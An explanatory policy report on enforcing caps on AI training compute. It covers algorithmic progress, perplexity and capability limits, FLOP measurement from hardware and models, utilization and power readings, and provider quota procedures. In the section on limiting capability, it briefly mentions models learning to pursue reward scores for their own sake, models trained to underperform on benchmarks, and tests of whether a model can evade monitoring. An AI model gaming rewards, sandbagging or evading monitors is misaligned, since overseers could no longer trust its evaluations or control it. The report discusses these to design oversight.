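A provider that doesn't inspect workloads can't apply most of these distinctions, because its meters don't show whether a job is updating weights or generating reusable text. It could, however, count every hour of machine use against the developer's allowance by default, unless the developer proves that the hour should be exempt. Nobody appears to have tried this, but it would give the developer, who holds the evidence, a reason to produce it.

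### Whether a fixed cap restrains capability

Even a perfectly enforced cap on training compute would not stop developers from finding better algorithms, which get more capability from the same amount of computation. Kaplan writes that this algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. That helps explain how Anthropic could advance the frontier in 2026 while training most of its models with less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less. Outside estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

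*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply in the same discussion points out that the statement covers "most" of the models released this year, so the largest ones may still have used more. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it for experiments as well as final training runs, and a per-model limit does not restrict the experiments.

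*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, reaching the same capability takes one-sixth of the compute after one year and 1/36 after two. The next table starts from a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and assumes 34% utilization throughout.

| Years from now | Compute for the same capability | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
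|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 38,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 6,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,060 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 180 |

The same arithmetic applies to developers who stay at the limit. After two years of progress, a run of 10^26 FLOP would achieve what takes 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP today, so models would become much more capable even if no one exceeded the limit.

A fixed cap would still slow progress considerably, though it wouldn't stop it. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If developers could keep that up while efficiency improved sixfold a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of 576 to 900 in two years. If training compute were frozen, efficiency gains alone would increase effective compute by a factor of 36.

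The sixfold estimate may also overstate what small developers gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, saves almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A developer with 1/36 of the compute might therefore get less than the full 36-fold benefit. A cap might also slow some algorithmic progress, because developers could never reach the scale at which certain ideas help.

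However, progress may have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Lowering the cap over time

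A regulator could lower the cap as algorithms improve, but offsetting a sixfold yearly gain would require cutting it by about 14% every month. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the European threshold twice a year, but at that rate algorithms would become about 2.4 times as efficient between reviews. Writing a schedule of cuts into the rule would avoid waiting for each review, but the schedule would depend on a forecast of algorithmic progress, which could be badly wrong. A sixfold yearly gain would offset the thousandfold difference between the 10^27 and 10^24 caps in the published proposals in less than four years.

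Experts disagree on whether to raise or lower existing thresholds. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower figure would capture too many models for regulators to examine properly, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They added that society may learn to cope with capabilities that once seemed dangerous, which is another reason to raise a threshold.

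Anthropic, by contrast, has lowered the threshold it recommends. It supported California's disclosure law, SB 53, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report on McCandlish's statement. McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss some capable models. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

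The case for a threshold of 10^26 looks weaker after Anthropic's disclosure than it did in 2025. Erben and colleagues wanted a threshold that would catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but a threshold can't do that reliably if most of a leading developer's new releases fall below it.

Lowering a cap makes it harder to enforce. In the table above, the number of machines needed for the same capability falls from 38,000 to about 180 in three years, and far more organisations can obtain 180. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement costs to rise as the number of actors able to break an agreement grows, and hidden facilities to become much harder to find as they shrink. Better chips and methods of training over slow connections add to the problem, because they let the same computation fit into smaller or more scattered sites. backslashN concludes from Anthropic's figures that plans that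 rely on watching every large cluster may fail if unmonitored machines can soon train dangerous models, or already can.

### Limiting capability directly

Another response is to limit what models can do rather than the compute used to train them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit of this kind in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen, and lower scores are better. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

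Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP because it reflects improvements in pre-training algorithms. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers it much better than compute alone for that reason. But OpenAI measures perplexity on a sample of its own code, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that scores may be hard to compare between companies with different training data and tokenizers.

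Kaplan mainly objects that pre-training is only part of training. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pre-training score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures, which show OpenAI's scores alongside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training score (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
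|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. A compute cap that left out reinforcement learning could also stop a weaker model and allow a stronger one. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pre-training could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores for their own sake. He would combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and external auditors working inside the companies.

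AI Futures Project suggests capping the capability of the models that companies use for their own AI research. The simplest version of this cap would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to judge whether a model's activity counts as AI research, but nobody would need to measure the model's capability. If regulators relied on benchmarks instead, a company could train its model to underperform on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research.

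A regulator that enforced a capability limit would also sometimes discover a violation only after the company had the model, because a benchmark score requires a model to test. A developer can forecast a model's strength from its pre-training score, as Kaplan notes, but the OpenAI figures show how much further training can add. With a FLOP limit, a meter can stop the job before it reaches the limit.

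Three proposals in the US Congress include parts of this approach. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a capability cap because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This alone would not prevent a company from training a more capable model and using it internally to develop the next one.

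## Measuring how much computation was used

A provider can't measure a customer's total FLOP directly, so it has to estimate the total. Erben and colleagues describe two methods, one based on the hardware and one on the model. The hardware method suits a provider that doesn't inspect workloads, although one of its four inputs is hard to obtain without the developer's help.

### Counting from the hardware

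The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

FLOP used = number of accelerators × peak FLOP/s of each × active seconds × utilization

Utilization is the share of the hardware's peak speed, as rated by the manufacturer, that a job achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language-model training.

Suppose a customer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days using 16-bit arithmetic. At 989 trillion FLOP/s each, the chips could perform at most 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. At 40% utilization, they would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

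If the cap is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a job counted at the ceiling reaches it on day 59. Counted at 40% utilization, the same job still has 38% of its allowance left on day 90 and could run for another 56 days. The customer would need utilization above 65%, which is higher than the usual range, to actually exceed the cap by day 90.

### Counting from the model

The second method starts from what the developer trained. For a dense transformer, the standard design for language models in which every weight takes part in processing every token, the formula is:

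FLOP used ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Producing an output takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of six. A model with 300 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the example above at 40% utilization.

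The formula omits some of the computation used to relate tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. The omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. They recommend a more detailed formula if training ever shifts mainly to texts longer than 100,000 tokens.

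A provider can't fill in this formula from its own records. A model with 600 billion weights and 8.5 trillion tokens would give the same total as the one above, and invoices show neither number. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the weights that are active for each token, so the developer also has to disclose how the model selects them. If the developer freezes some weights while training others, the frozen ones take four operations per token instead of six. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI infrastructure, relies for such calculations on a card that lists the model's architecture, the length of its texts and the number it processes at once. Its formula also gives inference only a third as many operations per token as training, so even a provider that could count tokens would need to know which of the two a job was doing.

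Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation. It is simple, it works for any training technique, and it lets developers keep their designs secret. However, it can't separate exempt computation from the rest.

The two methods usually agree within a factor of two. That is close enough to tell a frontier model from a small one, but not to enforce a cap. A factor of two either side of 3.1 × 10^25 runs from 1.5 × 10^25 to 6.2 × 10^25, which includes the cap of 5 × 10^25.

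In their draft guidance for regulators, Erben and colleagues suggest combining the hardware-based and model-based estimates by taking their harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the smaller number. This is risky for a cap, because the harmonic mean of two numbers is always less than twice the smaller one. If a developer declared a model-based total of 2.5 × 10^25, the combined estimate would stay below a cap of 5 × 10^25 whatever the hardware readings showed. An enforcer would do better to use the hardware figure and treat a large gap between the two estimates as a reason to investigate.

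### Chip activity and useful computation

Utilization is the hardest input for a provider to obtain, partly because people use the word for several measurements. The table separates three of them.

| Reading | What it measures | Does it require facts about the model? |
|---|---|---|
| "GPU utilization" in standard monitoring tools | Share of time in which the chip is running any program | No |
| Overall FLOP utilization | Share of the chip's peak matrix arithmetic that it performs | No |
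| Model FLOP utilization | Share of the chip's peak that goes into the operations in the model formula | Yes |

The first reading is easy to get but is a poor measure of computation, because a chip can be busy all the time while mostly waiting for its memory. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) trained small language models on six types of accelerator. When the chips processed one text at a time, they ran at about 1% of their peak arithmetic rate, but Nvidia's tools showed 40% to 55% utilization. On the AMD chip, the reading was 100% for every job. A provider that put this number into the hardware formula could overstate the total many times.

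Developers usually publish model FLOP utilization, which is also the version Erben and colleagues use in their hardware formula. But calculating it means multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, which requires facts that only the developer has. A provider that accepts the developer's utilization figure is therefore partly relying on the model formula.

Most of the arithmetic in AI training is matrix multiplication, for which Nvidia's chips have dedicated units called Tensor Cores. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia combine two readings that the chips already provide: the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are working, and the clock speed.

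Overall FLOP utilization = share of cycles with Tensor Cores active × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

An H100's Tensor Cores run at up to 1,830 million cycles per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If they are active in half of all cycles and the clock averages 1,464 million cycles per second, 80% of the maximum, utilization is 50% × 80%, or 40%. The provider can calculate this without access to the customer's code, including for jobs that would otherwise go unmeasured. In a review of a group of Nvidia's own clusters, only about 20% of the workloads reported model FLOP utilization.

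Pedersen and colleagues tested the method on 608 training jobs that an Nvidia research group ran on 8 to 5,888 H100s. Average utilization was 25.0% by the chip readings and 25.1% by the model formula. For individual jobs, the two figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, or about a quarter of a typical job's computation. The gap was smaller for large jobs, which matter most for a cap. For groups of jobs that used at least 768 chips, the average gap ranged from 0.3 to 4.1 points.

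Some of the disagreement came from mistakes in the model formula. One job on 288 chips reported 54% utilization when the chip readings showed 26%. The training software had treated parts of a mixture-of-experts model as four times their actual width, which roughly tripled the operation count. The corrected figure was 18%. The developer had no reason to deceive anyone, so an enforcer shouldn't assume that an honest declaration is accurate. The chip readings were still well above the corrected figure, so they weren't an exact measure of useful work either.

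Nvidia's staff obtained these results on the company's own chips and clusters. Unlike a customer close to its compute cap, the staff had no reason to make the readings look low.

### Where the errors come from

The Tensor Core reading shows how much of the time the units were working, but not how many operations they completed. An H100 works twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a 40% reading in the example means 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP if the customer trained in 16-bit, but 6.2 × 10^25, which would break the cap, if it trained in 8-bit. Nvidia's profiling tools can count operations by number format, but users have to run them on their own jobs, and the tools slow the jobs down.

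Developers also mix formats within a run. Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run on 6,144 newer GB200 chips that used 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic and sometimes switched to 16-bit alone. The number of operations per second stayed about the same after a switch, but utilization rose because the peak for 16-bit arithmetic is lower. A provider that multiplied this higher percentage by a mixed-format peak would wrongly record an increase in computation.

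The simplest rule is to count every operation equally, whatever its number format. Erben and colleagues adopt this rule, as does the European Commission (2025) in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. Erben and colleagues defend it by arguing that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in different formats. A provider would still have to know the format to count the operations. Where jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the smallest format and its higher peak rate, which may overstate the total.

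**Sparsity.** Some chips can skip half the multiplications when the weights contain zeros in a regular pattern, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting speed. For 16-bit arithmetic, the H100's advertised figure is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice its ordinary or "dense" speed. Most jobs don't have the required pattern, so a rule that used the advertised figure would double their totals. Mixture-of-experts models cause less trouble for hardware counting, because the chips never perform the operations for inactive parts of the model.

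Training produces intermediate results that the program needs again later. To save memory, developers often discard these results and recalculate them, which can raise the number of operations by a third. In one run that Pedersen and colleagues examined, recalculation accounted for most of the gap between the utilization calculated from the model formula (26%) and from chip readings (34%). The European Commission lets developers exclude recalculation, model evaluations and failed experiments from training compute, but a hardware meter counts them all. If a cap used the European definition but took its figures from chip readings, recalculation could inflate a developer's total by a third.

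Chips also do some unnecessary arithmetic because they process matrices in fixed-size blocks and fill incomplete blocks with zeros. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues, this padding increased the arithmetic for large matrices with convenient dimensions by 2% to 3% on average and about 9% at most. It could add more than 50% for small matrices, but large models rarely use them.

If utilization is an average over the whole rental, it already accounts for idle time, so the provider must not subtract that time again. Suppose the 10,000 chips ran at 40% utilization for 81 of the 90 days and stood idle for the other nine. Their average over the full 90 days is 36%. Multiplying 36% by 81 days instead of 90 would understate the total computation by a tenth.

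Hardware failures inflate the measured computation, but by less than their frequency suggests. After a failure, the developer restarts from the last checkpoint, and the meter counts the repeated steps twice. Erben and colleagues expect a failure about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, but cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilization by only 1% while Meta was training Llama 3. A separate log for each of 100,000 chips would also be unwieldy, so Erben and colleagues suggest letting developers submit averages instead.

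If a job uses several types of chip, the provider can calculate the computation done on each type and add the results. Averaging the chips' peak speeds first would give too low a total if the faster chips ran for longer. When several programs share one chip, standard utilization readings can't separate them, so the provider would have to give regulated jobs their own chips.

**Clock speed.** Chips slow down when they get hot or reach their power limit. In one sustained test by Pedersen and colleagues, an H100's clock averaged 1,352 million cycles per second, or 74% of the maximum. At that speed, the chip could not reach its rated FLOP/s even if its Tensor Cores were active in every cycle. The slowdown is easy enough to measure. In a similar test on a newer chip, readings every 30 seconds for 50 minutes gave utilization to within about 0.2 percentage points.

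A cap has to allow for these errors. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, which is workable for a duty to notify but leaves a lot of uncertainty around a hard limit. Under a cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer that reported 3.9 × 10^25 could have slightly exceeded the cap, and one that reported 7.1 × 10^25 could have stayed within it.

### What energy readings add

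A provider can check computation from outside the chip by measuring power draw, since a working accelerator uses more electricity than an idle one. This doesn't rely on the customer's software. Enskat and Wiesner compared the power readings reported by two types of chip with those from external meters on the servers. The chip and meter readings rose and fell together almost perfectly, differing by a constant amount that accounted for the rest of the server.

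Across nearly 3,000 training runs, power rose roughly in a straight line with model FLOP utilization, though the line differed for each type of chip. Each extra percentage point of utilization added about 4.5 watts on Nvidia's A100, compared with 1.2 watts on AMD's MI210. Fitting one line per chip type predicted power with an average error of roughly 10%. Also accounting for the number format and the batch size (how many texts the chip processes at once) reduced the error to about 1%.

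An enforcer would need to do the opposite and estimate computation from power, which magnifies the error. At the largest batch size, the A100 drew an average of 307 watts and its utilization averaged 28%. The chip's average power error of 11% is about 34 watts, which corresponds to 7.5 percentage points of utilization, so the estimate of computation would be off by more than a quarter. A provider that avoids inspection can't use the more accurate version because it requires the batch size, which is one of the customer's training settings.

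High power doesn't always mean a lot of computation. Going from the largest batch size to the smallest cut the A100's power draw by only 38%, to 189 watts, but cut its utilization by a factor of about 70, to 0.4%. Moving data in and out of memory uses electricity too. Low power is more informative, since a cluster that draws little more than its idle level for a month can't have been training at full speed.

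Enskat and Wiesner tested one chip at a time, so their results leave out the electricity that large clusters use for communication. They also switched off some software that production systems normally use to speed up training. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how well FLOP counts correspond to energy and training time. Electricity readings are therefore better for spotting a large discrepancy in another meter than for measuring total computation.

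### Nominal and delivered compute in Shanghai

A provider in Shanghai has tried to measure how much computation a varied set of machines delivers instead of relying on their rated speeds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the system and an August 2026 trial in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*. They work for KunlunMeta Research and designed the system for D-PIN, the distributed computing network that owns the trial site.

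The D-PIN SCU is a unit defined by a weighted score in which an H100 equals 1. Arithmetic speed counts for 35% of the score, memory bandwidth 25%, memory capacity 20%, connections between chips 15% and energy efficiency 5%. The system then reduces a server's score for slow connections, overheating, faults and capacity that is already in use. Eight fully connected H100s, for example, score 7.6 instead of 8.

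The site had ten servers with eight accelerators each, from Nvidia, AMD and the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and Muxi. Together they scored 59.5 units. They could have supplied about 42,900 unit-hours over 30 days at full utilization, or about 33,400 at the reported average of 78%. The company billed for about 33,000 unit-hours.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the bill comes from much the same calculation. It shows that the company didn't bill for more than its machines could supply, but not that the machines did the work. The 78% is also the share of the site in use, not the share of peak FLOP/s that the chips achieved. The definitions are confusing because the formula sets utilization equal to one minus the occupied share, which would make it the idle share.

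For individual chips, Li and colleagues compared the scores the company publishes, which draw on internal tests, with scores calculated from manufacturers' specifications.

| Chip | Published score | Score from specifications | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1.14 | 1.26 | +10.5% |
| AMD MI300X | 0.89 | 1.55 | +74.2% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.74 | 0.51 | −31.1% |
| Muxi C500 | 0.68 | 0.47 | −30.9% |

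Li and colleagues conclude that specifications alone can't show how much compute a machine delivers. The Nvidia tests also support this plausible conclusion, but this table doesn't prove it. The company hasn't released its internal tests, so nobody else can tell whether the differences reflect real performance or the way it calculated the scores. It set the weights from experience and hasn't yet run its own procedure for calibrating them. Three of the ten servers had no internal test results, so their scores came from specifications. As a result, the server with AMD's MI308X chips scored 8.50 and the one with MI300X chips scored 6.76, although the MI300X scores higher when both figures come from specifications.

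Even a well-tested version of this unit would be wrong for a FLOP cap, because a chip's score rises with memory and energy efficiency as well as arithmetic speed. An MI300X counts as 1.32 H100s by rated 16-bit speed but 0.89 by D-PIN's published scores, while a C500 counts as 0.24 by speed and 0.68 by D-PIN's scores. A developer with a limited allowance would choose its chips based on which measure the regulator used.

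The trial also shows that power figures can easily mislead. The site's electrical system was designed for 180 kilowatts, but the computing equipment needed only about 54.5. The paper calls the lower figure a measurement, yet derives it from the chips' rated power plus allowances for other equipment. It estimates about 68 kilowatts for the whole site, including cooling, assuming that the site meets Chinese efficiency standards. Treating the design figure as actual use would overstate the site's power by a factor of about 2.6.

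### Charging for the ceiling or for measured use

For each job, a regulator could count either the most computation the machines could have performed or the amount they actually performed, as estimated from readings. This choice can greatly change how much of a 5 × 10^25 FLOP allowance a 90-day rental of 10,000 H100s uses.

| Basis for the charge | FLOP charged | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, 16-bit speed | 7.7 × 10^25 | 154% |
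| Ceiling, 8-bit speed | 1.5 × 10^26 | 308% |
| Measured use at 40%, 16-bit | 3.1 × 10^25 | 62% |
| Measured use at 40%, 8-bit | 6.2 × 10^25 | 123% |
| Fixed rate of 60%, 16-bit speed | 4.6 × 10^25 | 92% |

Calculating the ceiling requires only the billing records that providers already keep, and customers can dispute little once the rule sets a rated speed for each chip. An outsider can also check the records. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) say in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that audits of the capacity cloud companies supply to customers could begin within about a year. They rate such audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive.

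But counting the ceiling against a developer's allowance penalizes inefficient jobs. Under a cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer at 20% utilization could put only 10^25 FLOP into its model, while one at 60% could put in 3 × 10^25, so developers with better engineers would get more training from the same allowance. Mistakes would also waste allowance. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics team that left a debugging setting on during a run on 256 H100s. Removing it raised utilization 2.5-fold, so until then the run would have used 2.5 times as much of its allowance as necessary for the same training.

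Charging for measured use avoids this, but it makes every reading worth disputing. A customer near its limit gains if the meter reads low, and a provider that wants to keep the customer has little reason to object. The readings need protection from both, especially when the developer owns the machines and meters. The provider also has to establish the number format, because the format can determine whether the job in the table has broken the cap. Li and colleagues use a billing rule that offers a partial safeguard: measured use can never exceed the ceiling. This catches impossibly high totals, but not readings that are too low.

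The fixed rate in the last row of the table is a possible compromise. A regulator could count every training job as running at 60% of the ceiling, the top of the usual range, and count less for a developer that showed lower utilization with trustworthy readings. In the example, the customer would stay within the cap without submitting readings. The rate would need regular review, because a developer that reached 70% would be using about 17% more computation than the provider counted.

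## Declaring a job, admitting it and stopping it at the limit

A provider can reserve a job's ceiling against the customer's cap before the job starts, then replace that figure with metered use as the job runs. The customer can't start work that might exceed its cap, and it gets back any part of the reservation its chips didn't use.

The procedure below combines proposals for regulating cloud companies with tools that data centres already use to control spending and share machines. No provider appears to use the whole procedure.

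1. The provider checks who the customer is.
2. The customer submits a usage profile, which gives the number and type of accelerators, their connections, the duration and the purpose of the job.
3. The provider converts the profile into the most FLOP the job could use.
4. If the customer's remaining allowance covers that amount, the provider reserves it. If not, it shortens or refuses the job.
5. The job starts, and the provider meters it.
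6. At regular intervals, the provider replaces the reservation with metered use.
7. The provider warns the customer as the allowance runs down.
8. When the allowance runs out, the provider pauses the job and refuses further work.

### Checking the customer

Ordinary customer records are easy to falsify, so the identity check must be more thorough for large rentals. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky customers. A bank may commission an intelligence report on a company and its beneficial owners, the people or firms that ultimately own or control it. This is expensive, but few customers rent enough machines to warrant it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds key personnel and the stated purpose to the list of things to verify.

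*SB 1047*, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required such know-your-customer checks. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would have had to repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much computing power again.

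Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited auditors compare a job's stated purpose with company registers, annual reports and financial statements. Unusually heavy computing by a biology laboratory, for example, would raise questions. They concede that a front company with a plausible line of business would probably pass. The comparison also does little to distinguish training from inference at a genuine AI company, whose business is consistent with both.

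### What customers already declare

Customers who book a cluster in advance already supply most of a usage profile. According to Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*, a customer states the number and type of machines, the start and end times, the location and which of its projects may share the machines. This table compares that form, as of November 2026, with what a cap would require. The last column is inferred from how a cap would work.

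| Part of the usage profile | On Google Cloud's form? | What a cap would add |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of accelerators | Yes | An official rated speed for each type |
| Start and end times | Yes | A new reservation for any extension |
| Connections | In part; the customer must accept closely placed GPU machines | Links to machines outside the booking |
| Users | Yes, by project | The company that owns or controls them |
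| Purpose | No | Training, inference or something else |
| Number format | No | The fastest format the job may use |
| Earlier training | No | FLOP already spent on weights that the job will train further |

In April 2026, Google Cloud already required customers reserving its TPU v5e accelerators to say whether they were for "batch" work, such as training, or "serving" work, such as inference. Google used the answer to decide how to reserve the capacity, so customers had a practical reason to answer correctly, but under a cap they might gain from a false answer.

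The duration is easier to enforce. When a booking ends, Google stops or deletes the machines, so a customer that declares 30 days can't quietly take 40.

Bookings on this system are small by frontier standards. Each request can cover at most 80 GPU machines for 90 days. With eight H100s per machine, that is 640 chips, which could perform at most 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, about a tenth of a 5 × 10^25 FLOP cap. Renting 10,000 H100s would take 16 requests or a separate contract. Google answers each request within a minute, and the only reason it gives for refusing one is a shortage of machines. A provider that had to investigate a customer's owners would need much longer.

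### Reserving the ceiling and refunding the difference

Suppose a customer with a cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP asks for the same 90-day rental of 10,000 H100s as before. The provider can't reserve the most compute the chips could perform in that time, because it exceeds the cap, so it has to refuse the request or cut the rental to 58 days. At 40% utilization, however, the chips would take 146 days to reach the cap.

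The provider can close most of this gap by reserving the time in blocks. It first reserves 30 days at the ceiling. At the end of each block, it charges the customer for metered use, returns the rest of the reservation and reserves the next block. The table assumes that the customer keeps to 40% throughout.

| Day | Metered use so far | Allowance left | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 30 days |
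| 30 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 30 days |
| 60 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 30 days |
| 90 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 22 days |
| 112 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 13 days |
| 125 | 4.3 × 10^25 | 0.7 × 10^25 | 8 days |

The blocks keep shrinking, but the job could run for 144 days before the remaining allowance was too small to cover another day at the ceiling. The customer could never have exceeded the cap, even by running every chip at full speed. This holds only if the job stays in 16-bit arithmetic. If the customer could switch to 8-bit, the provider would have to reserve twice as much per day, and the cap would cover only 29 days at the ceiling.

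*Budgets as code with Flyte, OpenLineage, and Marquez* (Prakash and Sahoo, 2026) describes much the same arrangement for company budgets, with a limit on how many accelerator-hours each team may use in a given period. Before a job starts, the software multiplies the number of chips by the expected running time, so eight chips for six hours count as 48 accelerator-hours. It compares the result with the team's remaining balance and allows, denies or delays the job. When the job ends, the software replaces the reserved estimate with actual use. For long jobs, it also updates the balance from periodic meter readings.

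Prakash and Sahoo's software admits a job and records its reservation in a single step, so two jobs can't claim the same balance. Suppose the customer in the example submits two 40-day jobs at once, each on its own 10,000 H100s. Each job could use up to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and would fit under the cap alone. If the provider checked both before recording either, it would admit up to 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP of work. The software also gives each job an identifier that it keeps when it restarts after a failure, so the provider can match every attempt to the original decision.

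A cap would require the provider to count FLOP, reserve enough for the longest time the job could run instead of the expected time, and never reset the balance at the end of the month.

The provider must also check that the accounts include every machine. Prakash and Sahoo treat a job without a team label as a violation. For international agreements, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data-centre operators keep a registry of running workloads and account for enough of their chip-hours to rule out a large hidden training run. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers add up the accelerator-hours of each customer's jobs and compare the total with the hours billed. In the example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days produce 7.2 million accelerator-hours, all of which should appear in the customer's account.

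### Quotas and allocations in use today

Operators of shared scientific computers have long rationed machine time between research projects. Many use a scheduling program called Slurm, which can cap each project's total processor-minutes or accelerator-minutes. In *Bank Account Allocations, and Node-Based Accounting*, a customer asks SchedMD, Slurm's maker, how to give users an allocation that works like money. SchedMD replies that the customer can set an allotment and either reset it each month or raise it whenever new funds arrive.

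SchedMD's *Resource Limits* describes two ways for Slurm to apply such a limit. In "safe" mode, Slurm starts a job only if the remaining allowance will cover the whole job. Without safe mode, it starts any job while some allowance remains and kills the job when the allowance runs out. If a project with enough allowance for 58 days on 10,000 chips submitted a 90-day job for those chips, Slurm would leave the job waiting in safe mode. Without safe mode, it would start the job and kill it after 58 days.

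Some of Slurm's settings would undermine a compute cap. Slurm can gradually reduce the past use it records for a project, which would restore allowance the project had already used. A job that has started in safe mode keeps running even if an administrator later lowers the limit below what it needs, so a regulator's monthly cuts to the cap would not affect runs already under way. Slurm can also fail to enforce a limit on one type of chip if the user requests accelerators without naming a type. A provider should therefore count the chips it assigns against the cap, whatever the customer requested.

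Commercial clouds have similar tools. AWS's *Allocating compute quota in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod task governance* explains how a company can divide a cluster's accelerators, processors and memory among its teams, which can borrow idle machines from one another. This limits how much hardware each team can use at once, but not its total computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes inference quotas at AWS, OpenAI and Google, which limit things like requests or tokens per minute. It suggests that governments could use these quotas to regulate AI, since changing them requires no new infrastructure. Inference quotas wouldn't restrain a customer that rents bare machines to train its own model.

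Google's spending caps come closer to a limit on the total. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, announced a preview in July. The customer sets a monthly limit on one service within one project. Google sends alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of the limit, then blocks further charges without deleting data. The block takes effect within minutes, whereas ordinary billing data can take hours to appear. In the preview, the caps cover four services, including the interface to Google's Gemini models, but not rented clusters of accelerators.

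These tools exist to control budgets and schedule work, and the customer or its administrator sets the limit and can change it. Google, for example, lets customers lift a spending cap with one click. A provider enforcing a legal cap could use most of the same tools but would have to prevent customers from raising or removing the cap.

### When to tell the regulator

A regulator that first hears of a large run when the allowance is nearly gone has little time to prepare. Erben and colleagues examined when developers could notify the European Commission that a model will cross its reporting threshold. Three to 12 months before training, a developer knows roughly how many chips it can get but is very uncertain about how much compute the model will use. It settles the basic design one to three months ahead and improves its compute estimate with test runs two to six weeks ahead. By the time training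 starts, the developer has already committed most of the resources.

They recommend notification when the developer commits resources to the main run, after it has a firm plan but before it has used most of the computation. They place this point between a few days and two weeks before training in their timeline, but typically three to four weeks before in their summary.

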